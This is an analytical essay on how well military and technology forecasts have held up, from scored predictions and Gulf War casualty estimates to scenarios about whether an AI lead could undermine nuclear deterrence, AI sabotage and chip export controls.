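Researchers have used a wargame called Intelligence Rising to study competition over AI. Players act as governments and technology companies racing to develop more powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. In those games, races between players tended to be destabilising, and cybersecurity proved critical. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. A forecast that follows a single company or country would leave out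 most of this, because the outcome depended on how rivals responded to one another.

The 43 games cannot show how often such things would happen in reality. If 30 of them had ended in a treaty, another 400 games would give a more precise estimate of how often players sign treaties, but not of how often governments do. The players are volunteers who lose nothing if they fail, and the designers decide which moves are available and what they lead to. The facilitators' impressions are also weaker evidence than a count of outcomes under fixed rules.

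The National Academies describe wargames as a way to explore how systems might respond in a scenario that someone has already forecast, and warn against using them as a forecasting tool. Several experts told their committee that traditional wargames suit only near-term technologies, because too much about later ones is uncertain.

Wargames are especially poor at measuring how long adaptation takes. A player can announce a new jammer in a minute, but a real army has to design, build and distribute it, so the game's controllers have to guess how long that would take. Their guess can determine the result. An attacker who needs a month to win will lose if the game lets the defender reply after two weeks, but will win if the reply takes a year. To judge which delay is more realistic, a forecaster has to look at how long replies have taken in actual wars.

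## Scored forecasts and cases without an effective reply

Famous failures such as Holtzendorff's cannot show how often military forecasts go wrong. A fairer test is to score a whole list of old predictions, including the dull ones. Researchers have done this several times for predictions about which technologies would exist, but much less often for predictions about what effects those technologies would have.

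### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked whether forecasts that American writers made in the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 had come true. They drew 81 statements from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an army project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and Ralph Peters's novel *The War in 2020*. The statements predicted, for example, that armies would have guided mortar shells and that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many targets on the ground.

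Ten senior army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically advanced country had built and tested the system, put it on sale, or begun to use it, even experimentally. When the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually took the prevailing score and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

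The average score was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 were at least half true, and 72 described a line of research that still looked promising. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) again put the accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on the definition, and recommended such forecasts to NATO's research managers.

| Kind of technology | Average score |
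|---|---|
| Sensors and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in view | 0.50 |

The first three rows cover information technologies, which together scored 0.87. The other four cover technologies that produce physical effects, which together scored 0.65. If half-true statements count as correct, the forecasters were right about 36 of the 38 information statements and 30 of the 43 physical ones. Kott and Perconti calculated that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 per cent of the time.

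All of these are performance forecasts. Kott and Perconti chose not to ask whether a system had succeeded in war, because whether a war breaks out depends on politics. By their rules, a prediction that armies would have satellite-guided shells would be just as true before and after Russian jamming made Ukraine's Excalibur shells miss. They also left out the same writers' predictions about how armies would fight, although they thought many of them were prescient.

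Kott and Perconti made other choices that affected the score. They turned hedged statements into firm ones, which penalised cautious forecasters, but they also dropped statements too vague to check and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. They were lenient about dates, counting a system that appeared in 1999 the same as one that appeared in 2019. They cite a much stricter 2013 study by Fye and three colleagues, which required a predicted event to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast's length from the predicted year, or nine years either way for a thirty-year forecast. Only 14 per cent of the forecasts that looked 11 or more years ahead passed.

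### O'Hanlon marks his own work

O'Hanlon's book supplied more of the 81 statements than any other source. He wrote it in 2000 to challenge the belief that a revolution in military affairs was under way, and in it he rated how fast each of 29 technologies would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant improvements of up to about 20 per cent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 per cent, and "revolutionary" meant that armies could do things they could not attempt before. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) rated the technologies again and gave himself an A-minus.

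| Rating in 2000 | Technologies | Same rating in 2018 | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | None |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 down to moderate, 1 up to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 up to high |

O'Hanlon left 19 of his 29 ratings unchanged. Someone who had written "moderate" next to every technology in 2000 would have matched 24 of the revised ratings, but would have missed computer hardware and software, the two fields O'Hanlon correctly rated revolutionary. A simple count of correct ratings doesn't give extra weight to the changes that matter most.

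He also assigned the grade himself, though he is frank about two mistakes. He underrated robotics because he had looked at technologies one at a time and did not foresee what small computers, sensors and aircraft could do in combination, or how eagerly American forces would use drones after 2001. He was right about how fast computers would improve, but did not adequately anticipate how vulnerable to enemies they would make the armed forces that relied on them. By 2017 a Pentagon advisory board could vouch for the cyber security of almost no major American weapon.

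O'Hanlon also listed missile defence, hunting submarines and most infantry combat as tasks that were hard in 2000 and remained hard. In each of them, an opponent is trying to defeat the new equipment. Sonar improved, but he thought submarines were probably getting quieter faster. Submarines are also hard to find because light and radio waves do not travel far through water.

O'Hanlon wrote in a later essay, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2020), that the hardest thing to predict had been how military organisations would respond to new opportunities and dangers. He expected faster change in the next twenty years than in the last twenty. Drones, which he had called a niche, became central to a major war after Russia invaded Ukraine two years later.

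### Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?" By their ratings, about 45 per cent were accurate.

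Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident. They had described a second list of 25 innovations, which they called less likely, as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser argues that they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. He allows for a milder reading, in which each prediction merely had a good chance. He also points out that no one polled other experts in 1967, so there is nothing to compare the 45 per cent with.

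About 80 per cent of the predictions about computers and communications were correct, against less than 50 per cent in the other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This may also explain the gap Kott and Perconti found.

Most of the 100 predictions were about what engineers would build, but a few depended on how other people would react. One of the four worst-rated was "inexpensive and reasonably effective" ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, which had to work against an enemy. Two of the others were about human hibernation, which failed even though no enemy opposed it.

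In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked Americans' predictions about new technologies and about their effects. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies themselves. Wise studied technology in general, so his result can't show how much of that difference came from opponents who adapted. It does suggest that Kott and Perconti's 76 per cent is a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts of surrender, casualties or the balance of power.

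### Iraq in 1991

The Gulf War is a rare chance to score several effect forecasts of the same event. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, officials and analysts estimated how many Americans would be killed or wounded in driving the Iraqis out. Most of the estimates in this table come from the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016), and Dupuy's own come from the Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991).

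| Forecast | Killed | Killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|
| Official estimate reported in the press, September 1990 | | 20,000–30,000 |
| Barry Posen, political scientist, November 1990 | 1,000 in the better case | 4,000–10,000 |
| Medical staff of the US command, December 1990 | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, military analyst, December 1990 | 1,049–4,136 | 3,000–16,000 |
| Trevor Dupuy, military historian | at least 1,300 | up to 15,000 |
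| John Mearsheimer, political scientist, January 1991 | under 1,000 | |
| **Result** | **148** | **615** |

The result comes from the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016). Another 235 Americans died outside combat. The official estimate was 33 to 49 times too high, and even Epstein's best case was nearly five times too high. Newspapers singled out Mearsheimer for getting it right. He had compared the quality of the two armies instead of running a model. However, his forecast of "under 1,000" would also have been correct for a war six times as deadly.

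One cause of the error was a change of plan. The early official figures probably assumed a frontal attack by a single army corps and a force of marines. Partly because they feared heavy losses, American leaders sent a second corps and attacked around the Iraqi flank. The forecast thus helped prevent the outcome it predicted, as Jellicoe's warning had in 1917. But the December estimate of 20,000 came after those reinforcements, so the new plan cannot explain most of the error.

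Analysts also overestimated the number of Iraqi troops. According to Mueller's *The Perfect Enemy* (1995), the American command estimated that 545,000 were in and around Kuwait when the war began. A study for the US Air Force later put the number at no more than 336,000, and a congressional report estimated that 183,000 were left when the ground attack started. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) shows that Dupuy assumed 480,000. If American deaths rose in proportion to Iraqi numbers, replacing his figure with 183,000 would cut his minimum of 1,300 deaths to about 500, still more than three times the actual number.

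The rest of the error came mostly from expecting the Iraqis to fight. In the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991), Epstein said that "the Iraqis didn't resist" and that his model did not apply to a war that hadn't happened. Mueller thinks most of the Iraqis' morale was gone before the six weeks of bombing that American commanders credited with destroying it. Iraqi soldiers had been getting about a week's leave for every three or four weeks at the front, and many never came back. He also blames Iraq's leaders, who had little strategy or tactics.

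Lack of time is a weaker explanation. The ground war was very short, but the Israelis in 1973 and the Taliban in 2001 adapted within days or weeks, and Iraq had more than five weeks under bombardment before the ground attack. Iraq did adapt in one area, hiding its mobile Scud missile launchers so well that the U.S. Air Force could not afterwards confirm destroying any. Stephen Biddle's simulations of the war suggest that a more competent army could have done much more with the same weapons.

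The forecasters expected the Iraqi army to resist more skilfully than it could. An accurate forecast based on the army as it was, with no allowance for adaptation, would have beaten nearly all of theirs. Those who then assumed that later enemies would be as passive made the more common mistake of expecting too little adaptation.

### Japanese merchant ships

Japan had years to respond to American submarines, but its response failed. The country imported most of its oil and much of its food and ore by sea. In the autumn of 1941, Japanese planners expected to lose 800,000 to 1 million tons of merchant shipping a year, which they thought new construction could largely replace. The loss forecast was roughly right for 1942, but in 1944 Japan lost close to 4 million tons.

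The planners had in effect made a static forecast about the American navy. In the first two years of the war, American torpedoes often ran too deep or failed to explode, but engineers and crews had fixed the main faults by the autumn of 1943. The American submarine fleet also grew, and codebreakers read the messages in which Japanese convoys reported their positions.

Britain had shown in 1917 that convoys worked against submarines, and Japanese destroyers had helped escort Allied ships in the Mediterranean. But Japan's navy had prepared for one great battle between fleets and regarded escort duty as unimportant. It did not create a unified command to protect shipping until November 1943, almost two years into the war. The army, the navy and the civilian economy each controlled their own merchant ships, so vessels sometimes sailed empty past cargo that one of the others needed moved. The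 escorts were too few and mostly poorly equipped. Their crews greatly overestimated how many submarines they were sinking, so commanders could not tell how badly their methods were working.

Organisation was the first obstacle to a Japanese reply, and industry was the second. By the time the navy took the problem seriously, Japan could not build enough escorts, radar sets and replacement ships, partly because submarines were sinking the ships that carried its raw materials. Japan had the industrial capacity for a reply in 1942 but no longer had it by 1944.

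The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that Japan began the war with 6 million tons of merchant shipping and added 4.1 million. By the end, 8.9 million tons were sunk or out of action. Submarines accounted for about 55 per cent of the losses, and aircraft and mines for most of the rest. A forecast made at the end of 1943 that assumed Japan would go on protecting its ships badly would have been about right.

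### The atomic bomb

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Americans had disagreed widely about how long this would take. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime science, wrote in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might take as long as twenty years. Eight weeks before the test, the CIA thought the most likely date was 1953.

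Groves had some reason for confidence, because the United States and Britain controlled most of the known high-grade uranium ore. He expected Soviet industry to be too backward to manage without high-grade ore. But the Soviet government mined poorer ore in Central Asia and eastern Europe, spent whatever the project required, and had spies who passed on details of the American design. The most valuable information, that a bomb would work, was public after Hiroshima.

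Copying the bomb therefore took only knowledge, money and time. Defending against it was much harder because its explosive power let a single aircraft destroy a city. In the Second World War, a defender who shot down one bomber in ten on each raid could wear out an attacking force, leaving only about 35 per cent of the original crews after ten raids. Cities could survive the damage done in the meantime. But if 100 bombers each carry one nuclear bomb to a different city, a defence that stops 90 per cent of them still loses ten cities. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 100, the defenders would need to bring down each one with a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

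In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie forecast that there would be no adequate defence against the atomic bomb. On the best day of London's defence against German flying bombs in 1944, he wrote, 97 of 101 were shot down, but if the four that got through had been atomic, Londoners would not have called it a success. His forecast has held for eighty years despite large improvements in radar and interceptors, so a claim that no effective defence exists against a weapon is sometimes correct.

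The bomb worked and opponents had no defence against it, but they could still change what it was useful for. It gave the United States less power than a forecaster might have expected. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the Americans had the bomb. Once both sides had it, each could deter the other by threatening to retaliate, and no government has used it in war since 1945.

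### Planning for wrong predictions

An enemy's reply to a new weapon may come in days, in years or never, and a planner who cannot tell which to expect has to decide how much to rely on any forecast. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, thinks American planners rely on forecasts far too much. In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), he calls long-term predictions about national security "consistently mistaken" and argues that planners should keep making them but prepare for them to fail.

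Danzig is mostly writing about a different subject from Kott and Perconti, though he seems to contradict them. He is concerned with where an army will fight, against whom and how. He cites a military planning document that imagined a British strategist who worried about France in 1900, Germany in 1910, and a naval race with the United States and Japan in 1920. American engineers designed the Abrams tank to fight the Soviet army, and its heavy fuel consumption became a burden in Iraq and Afghanistan, where fuel was hard to deliver. An expert in 1980 could have predicted the tank's engine accurately without predicting either war.

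Danzig recommends speeding up development while making some design decisions late, and building factories that can switch products quickly. He says equipment should be easy to adapt and the armed forces should buy more of it for short-term use. He wants the services and allied countries to compete and to own different kinds of equipment, so that one mistaken forecast does not affect them all.

These measures have drawbacks. Danzig accepts that competition would sacrifice some efficiency and some "jointness", the practice of planning and buying together. Different vehicles need different spare parts and training, and equipment built to last ten years must be replaced three times as often as equipment built to last thirty. Delaying a decision can leave soldiers using old weapons for longer. His advice would also make forecasts like O'Hanlon's less reliable. O'Hanlon could forecast twenty years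 ahead partly because American weapons take about that long to develop, so most of the aircraft and ships of 2020 were already under development in 2000.

Whether an adaptable vehicle is a better choice than a specialised one depends on how often forecasts are right. Suppose that a specialised vehicle is worth 100 points in the war its designers expected and 40 in any other, while an adaptable one is worth 80 in both. If the chance of the expected war is *p*, the specialised vehicle is worth 40 + 60*p* on average, which exceeds 80 only when *p* is more than two thirds. Kott and Perconti's 76 per cent should not be used for *p*, although it would favour the specialised vehicle, because it measures how often a predicted technology came to exist, not how often a predicted war turned out as expected. Connable (2026) argues in *Betting on blue* that NATO lacks adequate data on past land wars even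 to forecast what equipment it should buy.

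## Scenario studies: AI and military advantage

Forecasters of land war can study past wars, but no government has yet had a large lead in AI over a rival. People who want to know what such a lead would do therefore write scenarios, in which they assume that AI reaches a certain level and then work out what governments would build and how their rivals would respond.

### The claim

Some of these writers predict that a large lead in AI would give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its rivals could no longer resist it effectively. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a leading state could reassure others, defines the term more strictly, requiring that the state also be able to keep its position indefinitely. Anyone who forecasts an indefinite lead commits the fallacy of the last move unless they can explain why no reply would work.

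Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that AI would give a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang suggested that a nation that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

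In these forecasts, AI first takes over much of the work of improving AI, so a small lead grows into a large one. The leading state then uses its better AI to develop weapons that can disarm rivals quickly and cheaply.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions both steps. A state with very advanced AI might dominate a rival that has only today's AI, but not one whose AI is slightly behind. Rivals may also stay close, because current cybersecurity cannot stop governments from stealing AI models. On the second step, the paper cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance. They think military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

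Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the claim, because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities can refuse demands on the issues it cares about most, however good the rival's AI is.

### Pimpale's argument

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes in detail how an AI lead could remove that protection. According to Pimpale, an attacker must meet six requirements at the same time to carry out a counterforce strike, which is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used.

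- Prevent the defender from launching its missiles on warning, before the first warheads land.
- Find and destroy its submarines, each of which can carry hundreds of warheads.
- Find and destroy its mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry missiles.
- Destroy every missile silo, which takes almost a direct hit.
- Shoot down any missiles that survive.
- Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

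Pimpale argues that a disarming nuclear first strike is physically possible but has been too expensive. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI could do most of the design, software and paperwork that make military equipment expensive, and the leading state could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of submarines, laser satellites would detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow them. The state would also keep tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

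In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale judges a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, because Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a reply. He still expects some weapons to survive, so he thinks the plan needs missile defence to work.

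### The price of an interceptor

Stopping a missile currently costs more than building one. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging state still pays $1 million for a missile, defence will cost a tenth as much as attack.

That is a hundredfold fall in price, although elsewhere in the article Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military equipment tenfold. The example also assumes that every interceptor hits, but he puts the accuracy of current American interceptors at 55 per cent. If each shot is independent, four interceptors have a 96 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. The table shows what the defence would spend for each dollar the rival spends on missiles with one warhead each.

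| Price of an interceptor | One per missile | Four per missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 | $40 |
| $1 million (tenfold cut) | $1 | $4 |
| $100,000 (hundredfold cut) | $0.10 | $0.40 |

Even with a tenfold cut in costs, at today's accuracy the rival can still add missiles more cheaply than the leading state can stop them. Decoys would make the cost ratio worse for the leading state. Pimpale would use lasers to tell decoys from warheads, but that would require developing and building more equipment.

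His evidence on costs supports a smaller reduction than the one in the example. He examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration 21 to 22 per cent. Production and materials make up the other 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and development and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two to just over three. For a tenfold cut, production and materials costs would also have to fall by two thirds to four fifths.

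AI could lower the cost of some products, because production costs include engineers' salaries and parts that are expensive mainly because of engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. But Pimpale accepts that making interceptors in huge numbers depends on factory know-how that AI may not be able to automate, and he calls the fall in cost the central uncertainty in missile defence.

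### The lagging state's options

Pimpale's forecast accounts for how the lagging state would respond. That state could build more silos, submarines and mobile launchers and keep them on higher alert. Pimpale expects this to work until the leading state can counter each new weapon for less than it costs to build. The lagging state could also try to slow its rival's AI, but it would have to act before the most capable systems existed.

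The third option is a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power that each side uses for military research. The leading state would have little reason to sign, and it would expect a better deal if it waited, so Pimpale thinks the lagging state would have to offer a lot, such as access to its minerals and markets. To make its promise believable, the leading state could put older missile designs or AI models in escrow, and the lagging state would receive them if the leading state broke the treaty.

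The longer version adds that, as a last resort, the lagging state could threaten to set off nuclear bombs on its own territory that would spread fallout around the world. It would need no missiles to do this, but the bombs would do the most harm to its own people, and other countries would object.

Pimpale concludes that none of these measures is certain to work against a much stronger rival. He accepts that keeping the ability to retaliate is usually easier than taking it away, but he expects the state with better AI to overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender can produce the next one.

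### Countermeasures and the cost of failure

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that a defender would fall so far behind. They told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that AI could considerably improve the search for nuclear weapons. For example, machine learning can recognise mobile launchers in satellite images, which reduces the area an attacker has to search. But the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's, such as hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers, driving the real ones faster and playing recordings of submarines into the sea.

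Winter-Levy considers missile defence just as difficult. An attacker can add decoys, strike from unexpected directions or falsify its missile tests so that the defender's AI learns from misleading data. He cites a possible cost to the United States of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence might not stop underwater drones or smuggled bombs. Pimpale thinks sonar and torpedoes near coastal cities could handle the drones.

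An attacker also cannot rehearse the strike. Breaking into the enemy's command network as a test could look like the start of a war, and a model of the network is limited by what the attacker knows about it. Even destroying the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically.

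If the defender has 100 mobile launchers on the road with one warhead each, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37 per cent. If the attacker also has a missile defence that stops 96 per cent of warheads, the chance that none gets through rises to 96 per cent, which shows why Pimpale relies on it. But if the attacker misses one submarine with 200 warheads, the same defence would let about eight through. Interceptors that hit missiles soon after launch, before the warheads separate, would reduce that number. The attacker would be relying on all of these systems the first time they were used in war.

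Experts disagree about how much damage an attacker would accept. Many academics think that a strike that destroys 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons is useless, because the remaining 10 per cent could devastate the attacker. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese weapon was, and risk the country on it.

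Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't find the outcome reassuring. A state that fears for its weapons may build more of them or let junior officers launch them. Either step would make retaliation more certain but accidents more likely.

### AI for hiding

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that searches. According to *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), a pair of AI systems can learn to make convincing fakes. One produces false images or signals, the other tries to detect them, and both improve by competing. An army could use this method to imitate the radar or radio signature of a missile launcher. The army has all the data it wants about its own vehicles, while the searcher has only scattered and unreliable observations. Geist and Blumenthal call such systems "fog of war machines".

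Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) reviews Geist's later book, which gives two reasons why more sensors won't reveal everything. First, some of the data will be false, and a computer cannot work out which to ignore from the data alone. Second, many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule some of them out, but the calculation needed grows faster than anyone can add computing power.

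Lin notes that the second reason applies to the worst case. Many real situations may be easier, and approximate answers need much less calculation. They may be good enough for an ordinary battle but are much riskier in a counterforce strike, where a single overlooked submarine matters. A strong missile defence would make approximate answers more useful, so Geist's argument weakens Pimpale's plan without ruling it out.

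Lin finds it absurd to expect nuclear states to let their forces become vulnerable without responding. He adds that a defender can test countermeasures on its own equipment, whereas the attacker has to guess what they are. Chinese companies already advertise camouflage against radar, infrared and visual detection, and inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, according to Defense One (2025). The advertisements show that firms expect armies to pay to hide from AI, though not that the products work. American forces could use such methods too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), recommends uses of AI that rely on large numbers of weapons and on deception, among other things.

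But governments don't always respond to dangers they can see. CGSR's *2025 Net Assessment Workshop Summary* (2026), from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds that the United States has not adapted its strategic forces to Russia's new kinds of nuclear weapon or China's rapid expansion. The Soviet Union was also slow to make its submarines quieter. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the US Navy tracked them better between the 1960s and the 1980s than people usually acknowledge, though never well enough to destroy them all at once.

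### Building time against adaptation time

Winter-Levy and Pimpale are on opposite sides of this debate, but both describe a race between one state's military gains and its rivals' response. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm a rival. He allows three to five years just to build the missile defence, so two years is possible only if construction starts before the lead is large enough.

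Suppose the attacker needs four years to prepare. The defender notices after one year and needs two more to disperse its launchers and build decoys, so it is ready after three years and is never vulnerable. If the attacker hides its preparations for three years, the defender is ready only after five, and is vulnerable for a year.

Secrecy is therefore as important as speed. Winter-Levy points out that better software for analysing data the United States already collects could give it an advantage without visible signs. Sensors across the oceans and thousands of interceptors would be visible to everyone. Pimpale agrees that a large missile defence is hard to disguise, so the most important part of his plan would give the other side the most warning.

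Past adaptation times vary too much to settle the question. Russian jammers took weeks to reduce the accuracy of American shells in Ukraine. The Soviet Union took four years to copy the atomic bomb, and five to seven years to put multiple warheads on its missiles after the United States did. Nets and decoys are closer to the jammers, but a new class of quiet submarine could take longer to develop than Pimpale's whole building period.

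Better evidence would come from trials that let both sides learn. One team would hide real launchers or submarines, using any decoys it liked, while another searched for them with the latest AI. Researchers would repeat the trial for several years and record how long each side's improvements lasted. They could also track the contract price of interceptors, the time from a finished design to mass production, and the number of submarines each country keeps at sea. This would replace some of the guesses with data, though it would not reveal a rival's secret countermeasures.

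The present American lead seems too short for Pimpale's plan. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models are about seven months behind, and adds that armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. The lead could still grow if AI speeds up AI research. AI's progress in software is already ahead of Pimpale's schedule. He expected AI to handle software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but it already often finishes tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Factories and rocket launches may not speed up as much.

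### Sabotaging a rival's AI

A lagging state that doubts it can adapt in time may act first. According to a paper described in SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), if AI brings gradual benefits, a lagging state loses more from a war than from remaining somewhat behind. If AI brings a sudden and decisive advantage, the same state has a reason to attack before the leader gets it. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that such a state might accept the risk of nuclear war to protect its sovereignty.

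Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use this fear to discourage racing. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner control over the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how this sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. Unlike many forecasts of decisive advantage, the proposal takes the rival's response into account. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of the proposal in AI Frontiers, argues that no superpower would remain passive while another turned an AI lead into lasting dominance.

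The threat works only if each state can see what the other is doing and stop it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, says that any such scheme assumes there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks and his co-authors underestimate how hard it is to detect that progress.

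Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that AI development has no clear red line comparable to a nuclear attack in nuclear deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that if everyone expects an enormous advantage from superintelligence, no threat may be enough to stop a state from seeking it. She thinks threats against particular military uses of AI are more likely to work, as they have been with cyberattacks.

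Pimpale estimates that combining several kinds of cyber sabotage could delay a leading state's AI by several months. He cites an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who, apparently working alone, reportedly disrupted colleagues' training runs for months in 2024. A government could do more, but it would also want to steal the leader's secrets, and a saboteur who gets caught loses the access a spy needs. A delay of several months could remove most of a seven-month lead, but it would make little difference to a building programme that lasts years.

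The leading state could respond in several ways.

- It could tighten security, at some cost in speed. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has said that its security measures slow its development.
- It could spread its training across many sites, so that no single attack would stop it.
- It could move quickly, because destroying data centres mainly prevents the training of new models, and existing ones are cheap to run.
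- It could threaten to retaliate. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and the government might mistake a missile attack on them for an attempt to kill its leaders. Hendrycks and his co-authors would therefore put data centres in remote places.
- It could agree to slow its AI work if the sabotage stopped. Pimpale thinks the leading state would accept this only if the sabotage was already costing it a lot.
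- It could reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests, for example, writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow.

Most of these responses would make sabotage less effective or more dangerous. A forecast that mutual sabotage will keep the peace therefore needs to account for how the leading state will adapt, just as a forecast of decisive advantage needs to account for how its rivals will.

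### Chip controls on China

The United States already tries to slow a rival's AI by peaceful means. AI developers need a lot of computing power, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures AI chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Because these companies use American technology, Washington has been able to stop TSMC from selling certain chips to China and ASML from selling its most advanced machines there.

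In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that the United States or China could easily slow the other's AI by denying it chips. Chinese companies have responded to export controls by using advanced chips in data centres outside China and by turning to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. According to Pimpale, the controls also prompted China to invest heavily in its own chip manufacturer, SMIC, which still depends on older ASML machines and has tried to copy them. Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had trained models on the answers of its Claude models, which gives a developer some of the benefit of a rival's computing power without the chips.

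The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. It responded to the use of overseas data centres about four years later, in November 2026, with a rule on remote access. That was a long delay for a loophole that required only renting a computer in another country.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that controls cut the computing power Chinese companies can buy from 100 units to 20, that they rent 40 units abroad and that Huawei supplies 10. A forecast that counts only chips sold to China would put their total at 20 units instead of 70. If the new rule ended all the renting, the total would fall to 30, and a forecast that assumed the renting would continue would also be wrong. The rule's real effect will depend on how well the United States can enforce it and how fast Huawei can expand.

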